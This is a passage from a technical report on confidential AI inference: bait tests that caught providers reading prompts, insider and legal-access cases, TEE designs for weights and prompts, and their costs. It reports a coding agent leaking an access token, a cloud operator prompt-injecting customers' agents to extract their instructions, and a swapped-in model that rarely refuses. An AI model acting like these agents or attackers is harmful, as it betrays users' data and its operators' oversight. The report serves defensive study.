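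A few days after Moore's post, The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that Dragos had identified MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, as having exposed data from users who had opted out of storage. It says unidentified people accessed the data. OpenRouter, a large service that routes prompts to AI models, had already warned its users by email that third parties might have read prompts sent to MiniMax models and the models' answers. The South Korean report *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) says someone opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the prompts were sent.

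MiniMax's own systems may have kept and processed prompts that customers had asked it not to keep, or someone else may have had access to its infrastructure. The steady fetching over four months looks more like a routine data pipeline than an intrusion, but Dragos could see only the machines that opened the links, not who set them up or why.

### What OpenRouter and the providers did

On 22 November, OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints. An endpoint is one provider's connection for one model. Some of these endpoints belonged to providers that the researchers had flagged, and others lost the status as a precaution. OpenRouter notified all customers who might have been affected and said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is adapting the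 bait method to run such checks continuously, and will require validation before it restores an endpoint's status.

OpenRouter had not named the three providers by 1 December, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Citing a social media post, Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that they are "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Neither Dragos nor OpenRouter has said whether these are the same three providers that attackers broke into, so the two groups may differ.

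Several providers published accounts of their own in November. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, collected the first three in the table.

| Provider | What happened | Requests affected |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent put an access token in a public code repository, and someone used it to download stored samples of prompts | Three models, mainly on four days in June and July |
| Phala | An attacker took over a server running without its full protections and could read requests as it processed them | One model, through OpenRouter, from 21 October to 8 November |
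| Novita | A routing error sent more MiniMax requests to MiniMax's own service than customers expected | No period given |
| NEAR AI | An attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, a program for serving models | Requests on one server on 8 November |

Together AI's case is the most instructive about insiders. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, reports that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts, with authorisation, for routine software testing. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. Before any outsider gained access, the prompts were already in a private repository that some of the company's people and software could open. If an employee had browsed them out of curiosity, it would not have looked like an attack.

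Phala and NEAR AI both sell inference inside trusted execution environments. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that an intruder could have observed requests on the server, including ones running in confidential mode. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because a correctly identified program can still have a flaw that lets an attacker in.

Other outsiders reached stored conversations or the model itself. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second security incident at the inference provider Fireworks AI exposed some chats from Notion AI. Prime Intellect's *Notice regarding deepseek/deepseek-v4.1-flash, 8 to 10 November 2026* describes an intruder who replaced a hosted model with a copy that almost never refused harmful requests.

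### What bait cannot catch

The number of break-ins the Dragos test found is a minimum, because the test detects only readers who act on what they read. A competitor's analyst studying a customer's product plans would have no reason to try an AWS key, and a careful thief who suspected a trap would not use it.

The method also favours thieves who copy everything. Suppose a provider serves ten million prompts a day and 1,000 of them are bait, or 0.01%. An intruder who copies all the traffic is certain to collect bait. An insider who reads 200 prompts picked at random has a chance of

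1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>200</sup> ≈ 2%

of seeing even one. An insider who looks up one particular customer will see none, unless that customer planted bait too. A company worried about targeted reading could add canaries to its own prompts, which would catch a thief who used them.

Such a test can't detect the theft of a provider's model weights, even all of them, because copying them doesn't involve anyone's prompt.

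When someone takes the bait, the log shows an address and a time but not who employs the person. An attacker on a rented server might have broken in or bought the prompts from an employee. The log also doesn't show whether the person works for the inference provider or for the cloud operator whose machines the provider rents, since staff at both could have copied the same traffic.

### What the break-ins imply about insiders

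As far as anyone has established, outsiders breached the three providers. The breaches are still relevant to insider risk because an intruder who reaches a server gains roughly the access that some employees already have. Prompts were readable at the point of entry regardless of the retention flag.

More worrying, the earliest break-in went undetected for up to four months. Outsiders usually have to exploit a flaw or log in from an unfamiliar place, either of which can raise an alarm, whereas an employee uses approved tools at normal hours. If these companies did not notice a stranger copying their traffic, they would probably have missed an employee doing it. A copy made by the hypervisor beneath them would have been even harder to detect.

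None of this measures how many employees are willing to read customers' data. The providers may also differ from the largest cloud companies, which have bigger security teams and, in some cases, hosts that their own engineers can't log in to.

### Insiders in court and company records

Staff at technology companies have abused their access many times. In 2010 Google dismissed a site reliability engineer, whose job was to keep services running, who had read users' accounts. Gawker reported that he had spied on at least four teenagers, including a boy whose call records he went through. Google confirmed the dismissal and said it was spending more time auditing its logs, but that a limited number of people would always need access to such systems to run them.

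In 2019, US prosecutors charged two former Twitter employees with acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. One, Ali Alzabarah, was a site reliability engineer. According to the charges, he looked up the data of more than 6,000 users in 2015, including email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, although his work did not require it. Some of the accounts belonged to critics of the Saudi government. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter confronted him. The other, Ahmad Abouammo, had received a luxury watch and $300,000, and a jury convicted him in 2022.

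The clearest precedent for a state recruiting a technician is the Saudi government's use of a Twitter employee. His ordinary permissions gave him more access than his duties required, so the government didn't need an exploit or the consent of anyone in Twitter's management.

The case closest to frontier AI is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer whom a federal jury convicted in January 2026 of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. To avoid detection, he pasted their contents into the Notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs.

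Ding took designs, not model weights. His method of pasting text into a notes app would hardly have worked for 140 GB of weights, but it would work very well for conversations. The secrets belonged to his own employer, Google, so although Google is a cloud operator, the case does not show an employee accessing a customer's virtual machine.

In none of these cases did a cloud operator's staff steal a hosted model's weights or conversations. In 2019 a former AWS engineer stole data on about 100 million people that the bank Capital One stored on AWS. But she had left Amazon years earlier and got in through a badly configured firewall in the bank's own account, as any outsider with her skills could have done.

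### When the company decides to look

A company can also read a customer's data on purpose, through its normal chain of approval. In 2012 Microsoft was looking for the person who had leaked unreleased Windows software to a French blogger. The blogger used Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, so the company's lawyers approved a search of his mailbox without a court order. The search became public in 2014, when prosecutors charged the leaker and described it in a court filing. Microsoft said its terms of service allowed the search, then announced that it would refer such cases to the police in future.

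Controls against rogue employees would not have prevented that search, because requiring a second person's approval does little when the approver and the requester want the same thing.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts asking for local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company described the prompts as part of its anti-abuse measures and says it will stop sending them. Asking for data openly enough for others to notice is very different from reading memory through a hypervisor, but the case does show a cloud operator collecting information from its customers' agents for its own purposes.

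### Legal orders

A government can order a company to hand over hosted data, so it doesn't need to recruit an insider. Employees then read the data as part of their job. The fear of prison and disgrace that usually deters them now pushes them to comply, because refusing is illegal.

The main US statute, the CLOUD Act of 2018, requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. Investigators still need legal process, normally a warrant for the content of messages, and the provider can challenge it in court. Storing a conversation in Paris or Frankfurt does not by itself put it out of reach if an American company runs the data centre. The Act could presumably also cover a developer's model weights, because they are files that a customer stores with a cloud company.

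An investigator who wants users' conversations with a hosted model could go to the inference provider or to the cloud operator hosting it. In 2017 the US Justice Department advised prosecutors to approach the business that owns the data first, where practical, rather than its cloud company. Prosecutors can depart from this guidance, for instance when the business is itself a suspect. When a company receives an order, a court can also forbid it from telling the customer.

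In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, testified under oath before a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. A senator asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, and that it had never happened. He also said the company resists requests it considers unfounded.

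Microsoft cannot give a guarantee because of the law, which applies equally to Amazon and Google. His statement that no transfer had ever taken place is weaker evidence, because it is the company's account of its own record and secrecy orders may limit what its staff know or are allowed to say.

A private lawsuit can have a similar effect. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves, because the *New York Times* and other publishers wanted them as evidence in a copyright case. The order covered most ChatGPT users and business customers of the API, but not those with a zero data retention agreement, since OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. The duty to keep new chats ended that September. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying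 details removed.

Zero data retention therefore gave substantial protection against later court demands, but very little in the Dragos test against an intruder who was present while the data was being processed. How a provider can technically enforce zero retention depends on the design of the service.

A legal order can only obtain data that a company is able to produce. The Justice Department describes the CLOUD Act as neutral on encryption, meaning that it does not require providers to be able to decrypt data. A cloud operator that can't read a confidential virtual machine can therefore hand over only ciphertext. The law is less settled on whether a government could make an operator weaken the protection for future conversations.

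### How much the record leaves out

A case becomes public only if it is detected and then disclosed. The known insider cases came to light in ways that would rarely expose someone who quietly read prompts.

| Case | How it came to light | Time from first known act |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer | Complaints to the company, according to Gawker | A matter of months |
| Twitter employees | A warning from Western intelligence officials, according to the *New York Times* | Months to the company, about four years to the public |
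| Linwei Ding | Google noticed a later upload, then learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as head of a start-up | About 19 months |

The Google engineer is said to have taunted his victims with what he had found, and Ding appeared at an investors' conference, but an insider who reads a rival's conversations and tells no one gives nobody a reason to investigate. An account database usually logs each access, which makes detection easier, but a read from the hypervisor leaves no entry in any log the customer can see.

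Other cases stay out of the public record because companies don't disclose them. Data breach laws generally require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak, but a company that loses a trade secret may have no duty to tell the public, and one that catches an employee snooping can dismiss him without saying why. In 2021 the news site Motherboard published figures from an internal Google document showing that Google had dismissed 36 people over security matters in 2020, and that about a tenth of that year's allegations concerned misuse of systems, which can include looking at user data. Hardly any of those cases became public individually.

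A short calculation shows how little a clean record would prove. Suppose ten companies had hosted valuable models for three years each, and the public knew of no theft of weights by their staff. Let p be the yearly chance of such a theft at one company, and d the chance that a theft becomes public. A clean record over 30 company-years then has the probability

(1 − pd)<sup>30</sup>.

If every theft became public, a p above 9.5% would leave less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases, so it would be reasonable to rule out such values. If only one theft in ten became public, the same reasoning would rule out only values above 95%. Neither assumption rules out Habryka's guess of 6% for three companies together, or a figure close to zero.

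The bias can also make careful companies look worse than careless ones. Miller points out that providers using TEEs are overrepresented among the recent cases, given that they carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic. Their protections may have failed more often, or attackers may have found them more interesting. Companies that sell privacy also have a stronger reason to publish a report when something goes wrong. OpenRouter says not all the affected providers have made public statements.

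Bait avoids part of this problem, because the researcher learns of the theft without the provider's help and can publish it without the provider's consent. Dragos found in five months what three companies had missed in their own systems. A researcher could test cloud operators the same way, for example by renting ordinary virtual machines and leaving unique credentials in memory without ever sending them anywhere. Any later use of those credentials would point to the machine or the people who run it. The test would not detect an insider who wanted only the weights.

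## Protections in service: designs, audits and measured costs

When a Google or Microsoft engineer asks to see a cloud customer's data, the customer can approve or refuse the request. AWS built its servers so that its engineers have no way to log in.

Google's Access Transparency service logs each time its staff access a customer's content, and why, and its Access Approval service requires them to get the customer's consent first. Microsoft's Customer Lockbox works similarly, and a support engineer's request lapses if the customer doesn't answer within four days. Both companies make exceptions. Microsoft, for example, doesn't ask for consent in emergencies such as a major outage, or when answering a legal demand. These services control engineers who use the company's official tools. If an engineer reached the hypervisor another way, the customer would probably not find out, because the engineer's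 employer also writes the log.

### AWS Nitro and its outside review

AWS's virtual machines run on Nitro, a combination of custom circuit boards, a security chip and a small hypervisor. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read a virtual machine's memory. Engineers maintain the servers through a limited set of logged commands, none of which returns customer data. As a result, they can't debug a faulty server in place. In rare cases, they have to reproduce the fault on separate test hardware at the customer's request. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company as saying the design also covers its GPU servers and its own AI chips.

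AWS hired the security firm NCC Group to examine these promises in late 2022. *API de AWS Nitro System y declaraciones de seguridad* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the Spanish edition of the firm's report, covers seven claims, including that staff can't log in to a host, that no maintenance command exposes customer content, and that hosts run only signed software. Redford and Kuan concluded that the design fully supported all seven. They found no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections, and they judged that a malicious employee could do about as much damage as a small hardware failure.

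The review covered only the design. The reviewers interviewed Nitro's engineers and used an AWS system to read internal documents, without taking copies. They ran no tests and wrote that they could not vouch that the real system matched the design. The review excluded the firmware, the Nitro boards, physical security and the hypervisor, which is the most important component for a customer worried about someone reading memory through it.

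The review therefore provides good evidence that AWS carefully planned to remove its engineers' access, but weaker evidence that they have no way left to get it. The review also doesn't cover AWS acting as a company. AWS writes the hypervisor, signs the software that hosts accept and runs the system that verifies the hosts. An engineer acting alone can't install a different hypervisor, but the company could presumably sign one.

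As further evidence, a later presentation by AWS (2026) lists contract terms that make the access limits legally binding and a new technical paper on the Nitro Isolation Engine. AWS has used mathematical proof to check that the engine's code isolates customers correctly. Such a proof can cover every possible input, which testing can't, but it depends on the hardware behaving as the proof assumes. AWS also says in the presentation that NCC Group "affirmed all Nitro System security claims", but a review of seven claims on paper can't support a statement that broad.

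Nitro keeps AWS's host engineers out of a rented virtual machine, but it doesn't keep out the renter's own staff. To exclude the renter's staff, AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* recommends a specially configured, attestable machine image. On Bedrock, AWS runs the software inside the virtual machines, so Nitro alone doesn't exclude the AWS staff who operate it. AWS says Mantle, a newer inference engine for Bedrock, shuts out those operators as well.

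### Services that aim to shut out the provider

Apple, Google, Meta and Cohere each offer a service designed to prevent even the company running the model from reading the prompts. All four services rely on attestation.

| Service | Protected hardware | What outsiders can inspect | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Apple's own server chips | Software images for every production release, and source code for some parts | Apple, as chip designer, software author and operator |
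| Google Private AI Compute | AMD processors and Google's own AI chips | A technical brief and an audit report | Google and AMD |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Software fingerprints in a log kept by Cloudflare, and images for researchers | AMD, NVIDIA, and Meta for its code and physical security |
| Cohere Model Vault Encrypted | Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs | Build process, security policies and container images, according to Cohere | The chip makers, Intel's attestation service and some closed firmware |

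Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Each server attests to the software it started with, and the phone sends a request only if that software's fingerprint appears in a public log that Apple can add to but not edit. The servers have no remote login and keep no user data after answering.

Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the sender's IP address. This makes it harder for an insider who has secretly compromised one server to steer a particular person's requests to it, because the insider can't easily tell whose requests are whose. Google and Meta use relays for the same reason.

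Apple gave auditors and selected researchers early access, then released tools that let anyone run the server software on a Mac. It also offered up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. This invites far more scrutiny than a single audit, but outsiders still can't inspect the chips in Apple's data centres. Apple also writes the phone software that checks the attestation.

NCC Group reviewed Google's service, which launched in November 2025, in more technical depth than it had reviewed Nitro. It found a timing leak in the relay that could, under some conditions, help to identify users, and three flaws in the attestation system that could let an attacker disrupt the service. Google considered the timing leak low risk because many people use the system at once, and said it was working on fixes. NCC Group concluded overall that Google had limited the risk of exposure well, except in the case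 where Google as a whole organisation decided to expose the data. The same exception would apply about equally to Apple's service and AWS's Nitro.

Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp, such as message summaries. The security firm Trail of Bits examined it before launch and found serious flaws, which Meta fixed. In one, the protected machine read a settings file after the hardware had taken the machine's fingerprints. A malicious host could have used that file to load its own code, and the attestation would still have passed. In another, the fingerprints did not cover the host's description of the virtual hardware, so attestation would not have detected changes to it.

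Cohere's service comes closest to the case of a developer renting machines from a cloud operator. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that it launched on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge to Model Vault customers. Cohere attests the confidential virtual machine, the GPU and the software running on them. Intel's attestation service compares the evidence with registered values, and the customer's software checks the result before sending anything. Intel also offers a way to verify the attestation service itself. The cloud operator can still see when requests arrive, how large they are and which model they use.

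Public sources leave it slightly unclear how much of Cohere's code is open. Cohere's documentation describes the build process and container images as open source, while Kerner says the company plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or leak data. Cohere's security documentation mentions no completed outside audit. Kerner couldn't determine whether the service verifies itself on every request or only at start-up, although a Cohere director said that every answer comes with an attestation report.

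### How encrypted weights reach the GPU

These services mainly promise to protect conversations. Protecting the weights from a cloud operator takes a separate procedure. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, combined with a confidential GPU, works as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key. It then encrypts ("wraps") the data key with a second key, which stays in a key service, and puts the encrypted weights in cloud storage.
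2. The cloud operator's software starts the TEE and copies in the encrypted weights. The program inside is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets.
3. The loader generates a temporary key pair and sends the key service an attestation document containing the public half, along with the wrapped data key.
4. The key service checks the signature and the program's fingerprint. If both are acceptable, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it to the temporary public key and sends it back.
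5. The loader recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in protected CPU memory.
6. The CPU encrypts the weights again, under a key it shares with the GPU, and the GPU decrypts them in its own memory.

The last step is roundabout because an H100 can't read the CPU's protected memory directly (Li, Gim and Zhong, 2024, *Confidential Prompting*). All data between them passes through a buffer in ordinary memory, which the hypervisor can read, so it has to be encrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a simpler arrangement in which the key service releases the key only to the GPU. The CPU then passes along data it can't read and needs no TEE of its own.

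Encrypted weights can still be worth stealing. The operator handles the encrypted files throughout and could keep a copy, which would become readable if the key leaked years later.

### When the cloud operator holds the keys

The procedure above does not protect against the cloud operator if the developer uses the operator's own key service, even though the steps look the same. Most developers would find that service convenient, as it often supports attestation already. But the policy "release this key only to an attested TEE" is a setting in software that the operator runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the operator could bypass the policy and decrypt the weights itself.

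The developer could instead run the key service on its own machines. It would then have to protect the keys, secure a connection over the internet and check attestation documents correctly. A mistake in checking the documents could release the key to a fake TEE. A third option is to run the key service inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected hardware, as RAND requires for its top two security levels. But some TEEs have no trusted permanent storage. The key might then exist only in the memory of machines that have to stay on, and if they all stopped, nobody could decrypt that copy of the weights.

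For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A thief would then have to act during those short periods, when someone is more likely to be watching. The paper also recommends limiting how much data one key encrypts. The usual form of encryption, AES-GCM, can process at most about 69 GB as a single message, so a 140 GB model must be split into at least three messages.

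### When one party builds the program

Attestation identifies a program, but someone still has to establish what it does. A cloud operator could publish harmless source code, compile a version with an added line that copies the decrypted weights to the host, and give the developer that version's fingerprint. If the developer reads the harmless code, approves the fingerprint and releases the key, every check passes and the operator gets the model. A developer that builds the program alone could similarly add a line that copies out users' prompts.

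The paper's best remedy is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces the same program. Each party compiles the code separately and compares fingerprints, so a hidden line would show up as a mismatch. This is difficult because the compiler, the container image and the final packaging must all produce identical results. Where that isn't possible, specialists can compare the finished program with its source, or everyone can use a program that an independent group has built and checked.

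Even a reproducible build can be compromised if everyone builds it with the same tampered tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 demonstration in which build tools for Intel's SGX were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

### When an old version can still get the key

Suppose version 1 of the loader has a bug that lets the host run its own code inside the TEE. The developer moves all its servers to version 2 but leaves version 1's fingerprint on the key service's approved list. An insider at the cloud operator can start version 1, which produces a valid attestation because it really is version 1. The key service sends it the key, and the insider uses the old bug to take the weights.

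The developer can prevent this by removing the old fingerprint as soon as it retires a version, especially one with a known flaw. It has some reason to delay, because deleting a fingerprint too early would stop any remaining old servers from restarting. If an attacker may already have used the old version, the developer also needs to encrypt future models with a new key.

A TEE in debug mode can produce a genuine attestation even though the host can inspect its memory, so the key service has to refuse to release keys to it.

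### What protection costs in speed

Chrapek and colleagues measured how much TEEs slow down language models. Most of their tests used Llama 2 on Intel server processors, with prompts of 1,024 tokens and answers of 128.

| Setup | Slowdown | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| SGX, one processor | 4.8–6.2% | The same machine without a TEE |
| TDX, one processor | 5.5–10.7% | The same machine without a TEE |
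| TDX, one processor | 3.0–7.0% | An ordinary virtual machine |
| TDX, two processors | 12.1–23.8% | The same machine without a TEE |
| SGX, two processors | Up to 230% | The same machine without a TEE |
| H100 in confidential mode, 7-billion-parameter model | 4.4–7.5% | An ordinary H100 virtual machine |

The slowdown from TDX is modest when the model fits on one processor. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 needed two, and with TDX it could no longer produce a word every 200 milliseconds, roughly human reading speed. Much of the slowdown with two processors came from software that put data in the memory attached to the wrong processor, so better drivers might reduce it. A document-search system running entirely inside TDX was 6 to 7% slower.

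On the H100, the slowdown shrank as the researchers processed more requests at once or used longer prompts. Most of the added time comes from starting each piece of work and moving data between the CPU and GPU, and it makes up a smaller share of the total in larger jobs. A busy commercial service may therefore see less slowdown.

The largest hosted models need many GPUs, but the H100 test used only one. The H100 doesn't encrypt its direct links to other GPUs, so protected traffic has to go through the host. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 GB per second between confidential single-GPU machines, compared with 40 GB per second for ordinary ones. Newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt their links. A developer can't use the figures in the table to estimate the overhead of protecting a frontier model spread over dozens of GPUs.

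A protected CPU can be cheaper than a protected GPU. With few simultaneous requests and short prompts, a protected H100 GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU, because much of the GPU's capacity sat idle. The costs were about equal at 128 simultaneous requests.

### Petridish: keeping prompts from the model's own software

In the usual confidential service, the model developer's software runs inside the TEE and receives every prompt. Li and colleagues designed Petridish for users who don't trust that software and developers who won't publish it. Everything runs in one confidential virtual machine, which keeps out the cloud operator. Inside it, each user has a separate process that processes that user's prompt and stores its KV cache. A shared process generates the answers for all users without receiving their prompts.

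This works because of how a model uses earlier text. For each new token, it calculates a weighted average over all the previous tokens, a step called attention. Petridish calculates one average for the prompt, A<sub>in</sub>, and another for the answer so far, A<sub>out</sub>, then combines them:

A = (γ<sub>in</sub>A<sub>in</sub> + γ<sub>out</sub>A<sub>out</sub>) / (γ<sub>in</sub> + γ<sub>out</sub>),

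where γ<sub>in</sub> and γ<sub>out</sub> are the total weights of the two parts. If the prompt's tokens have a total weight of 3 and an average of 10, and the answer's have a total weight of 1 and an average of 2, the combined average is (30 + 2)/4 = 8. That is exactly what the model would have calculated from all the tokens together, so splitting the work doesn't change the answer.

The alternative to Petridish is to give every user a private copy of the model. A model with 13 billion parameters takes up 26 GB, so only three copies fit on an 80 GB GPU. In tests with up to 32 users on an H100, Petridish's delay was about a fifth of that with private copies. It was still much slower than an ordinary shared service, mainly because the processes constantly exchange data through the CPU. With the GPU's confidential mode turned off, the delay fell by about two thirds.

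The main weakness is that the shared process has access to the answers. A summary of a contract or a translation of a letter reveals most of the prompt. Li and colleagues acknowledge that users who need to hide the answers should use private copies instead.

They also argue that an attacker typically couldn't recover the prompt from its attention averages, because averaging discards information. Their paper doesn't test this, and people made a similar argument about hidden states before Nikolaou and colleagues recovered prompts from them. The shared process receives a new set of averages at every layer for every token it writes, so an attacker who controlled it would have a lot of data to use.

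Petridish assumes an honest-but-curious developer. A malicious developer could insert "repeat the prompt" into the answer as the model writes it, and the model might comply. Li and colleagues suggest that the user's process could detect this from a sudden shift in attention, using other researchers' method, but they did not build this check into their system.

### SpliTEE: using a GPU that nobody protects

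*SpliTEE* (Batan Arachchige, Carpentier and colleagues, 2026) is for servers that have a protected CPU but an ordinary GPU. Like Talaria, it masks the values sent to the GPU with random noise, but it draws fresh noise for every number instead of using a fixed public matrix, so it avoids Talaria's apparent weakness. The CPU has to prepare in advance both the noise and the terms it will subtract, and it uses each set only once.

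| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Time compared with an ordinary GPU |
|---|---|
| CPU without protection | 13 times as long |
| Everything inside TDX | 14 times as long |
| SpliTEE | 8.4 times as long |

These are averages over 45 prompts of about 100 tokens. TDX added only about 8% to the CPU's time, similar to what Chrapek and colleagues found. The rest of the gap comes from using a CPU instead of a GPU. A confidential GPU is far faster than SpliTEE, so SpliTEE makes sense mainly where no confidential GPU is available or where the user doesn't trust one.

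More noise hides the prompt better but causes larger rounding errors. The researchers set the amount with a privacy parameter, ε, and smaller values add more noise. All 100 test answers were identical to the original model's at ε = 10, and 84 were at ε = 1. With the most noise, only 10 were identical, although the answers remained close in meaning.

A trained attack recovered nearly 80% of the prompt without noise, but with noise its output matched the prompt no better than an unrelated prompt would. The formal guarantee is much weaker than a small ε suggests, because it covers only a single transfer to the GPU. The 3-billion-parameter model makes 169 such transfers in each pass, so by the standard rule for combining these guarantees, the overall privacy parameter grows by a factor of √169, or 13, before the model generates the second token of its answer. Batan Arachchige and colleagues concede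 that covering every transfer would take an overwhelming amount of noise, so the case for SpliTEE's privacy rests on the failure of the attacks they tried.

In SpliTEE, the GPU holds the weights in readable form, so the cloud operator could copy them. SpliTEE assumes that the GPU returns correct results. Slalom, the earlier system that inspired it, included a quick check of those results, but SpliTEE leaves that out.

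### An operator that can't look can't spot intruders

Hardware that stops a hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's memory also stops it from searching that memory for malicious software. An intruder who breaks in through a flaw in the model-serving software could therefore hide in the virtual machine and copy weights or prompts. The intrusion at NEAR AI shows that such break-ins happen.

Qu and colleagues built RealmEye, a firmware-based inspection tool, for Arm's version of confidential computing. The firmware reads the virtual machine's memory, encrypts what it finds and sends it to the owner through the hypervisor, which handles only the ciphertext. The firmware can also control when scans happen, because a malicious hypervisor that knew the timing could warn an intruder to hide the evidence before each one.

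In tests with a real rootkit, software that hides an intruder's activity, RealmEye found a process that the virtual machine's own tools could no longer detect. It also found the two system functions the intruder had altered. The researchers ran these tests in a simulator because no commercial hardware of this type existed yet. An earlier system, 00SEVen, does a similar job on AMD processors. Qu and colleagues know of no public equivalent for Intel's TDX.

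This works well when the virtual machine's owner is entitled to see everything in it, as when a bank runs a model on its own records. It is more awkward for a service like Cohere's, where the owner is the provider and a tool that let it read the machine's memory would also expose customers' prompts. The provider could limit the tool to reporting process names and altered system functions, but customers would then need attestation of that limit too.

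### Private inference makes misuse harder to monitor

Model providers use automatic classifiers and human review of stored conversations to look for users who are trying to build weapons, break into computers or run scams. A provider that can't read conversations can't review them, and if a relay hides who sent each request, the provider can't easily connect individually harmless questions from the same user.

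Providers could run the classifier inside the TEE, where it could check the prompt and block a dangerous answer without anyone reading either. That would preserve much of the real-time protection. However, the parties would have to agree on an exception to the rule from Pattern Labs and Anthropic that the program should do nothing with users' data beyond what inference strictly requires.

Publishing the classifier's details lets attackers practise against it on their own computers, but if the provider keeps them secret, users can't tell whether the classifier looks for weapons or for the name of a particular journalist. One compromise is to publish the surrounding code and attest that the secret classifier can only block an answer and can't report anything to the provider.

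Human review is harder to replace. The TEE could follow a published rule to send out conversations that the classifier flags. On a service with a million conversations a day, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would expose about 1,000 innocent ones daily. Some customers would object to far fewer. Kerner cites reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton restricted their use of Anthropic's models after it changed its data retention policy.

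The objection seems strongest for the most capable models, where a single missed user could do great harm, and for anonymous services open to anyone. It is weaker for a business product like Cohere's, which gives each customer a dedicated deployment. The provider knows who the customer is, and the contract can require the customer to monitor its own staff.

### What an audit proves, and for how long

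An audit shows what competent people found in the parts they examined during a certain period. NCC Group described its Nitro review as a point-in-time assessment that offered no assurance about later changes. AWS still cites the review in 2026, more than three years after NCC Group completed it.

Attestation can partly solve this problem. If an auditor publishes the fingerprint of the exact program it examined, customers can check that the server is running that program. Once the provider updates its software, they can see that the audit no longer applies. Providers may update every few weeks, far more often than anyone will pay for a full review, so auditors would probably have to check only the changes between versions. Customers cannot make a similar check with Nitro's review, because it covered a design and not a particular build.

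An unchanged program can also become unsafe when researchers find a new attack. TEE.fail undermined services that relied on Intel's attestation without any change to their code, and the attack on attested TLS affected Meta's Private Processing despite its audit. A customer who relies on an audit therefore needs to know its date, the version it covered and which attacks on the underlying hardware researchers have published since.
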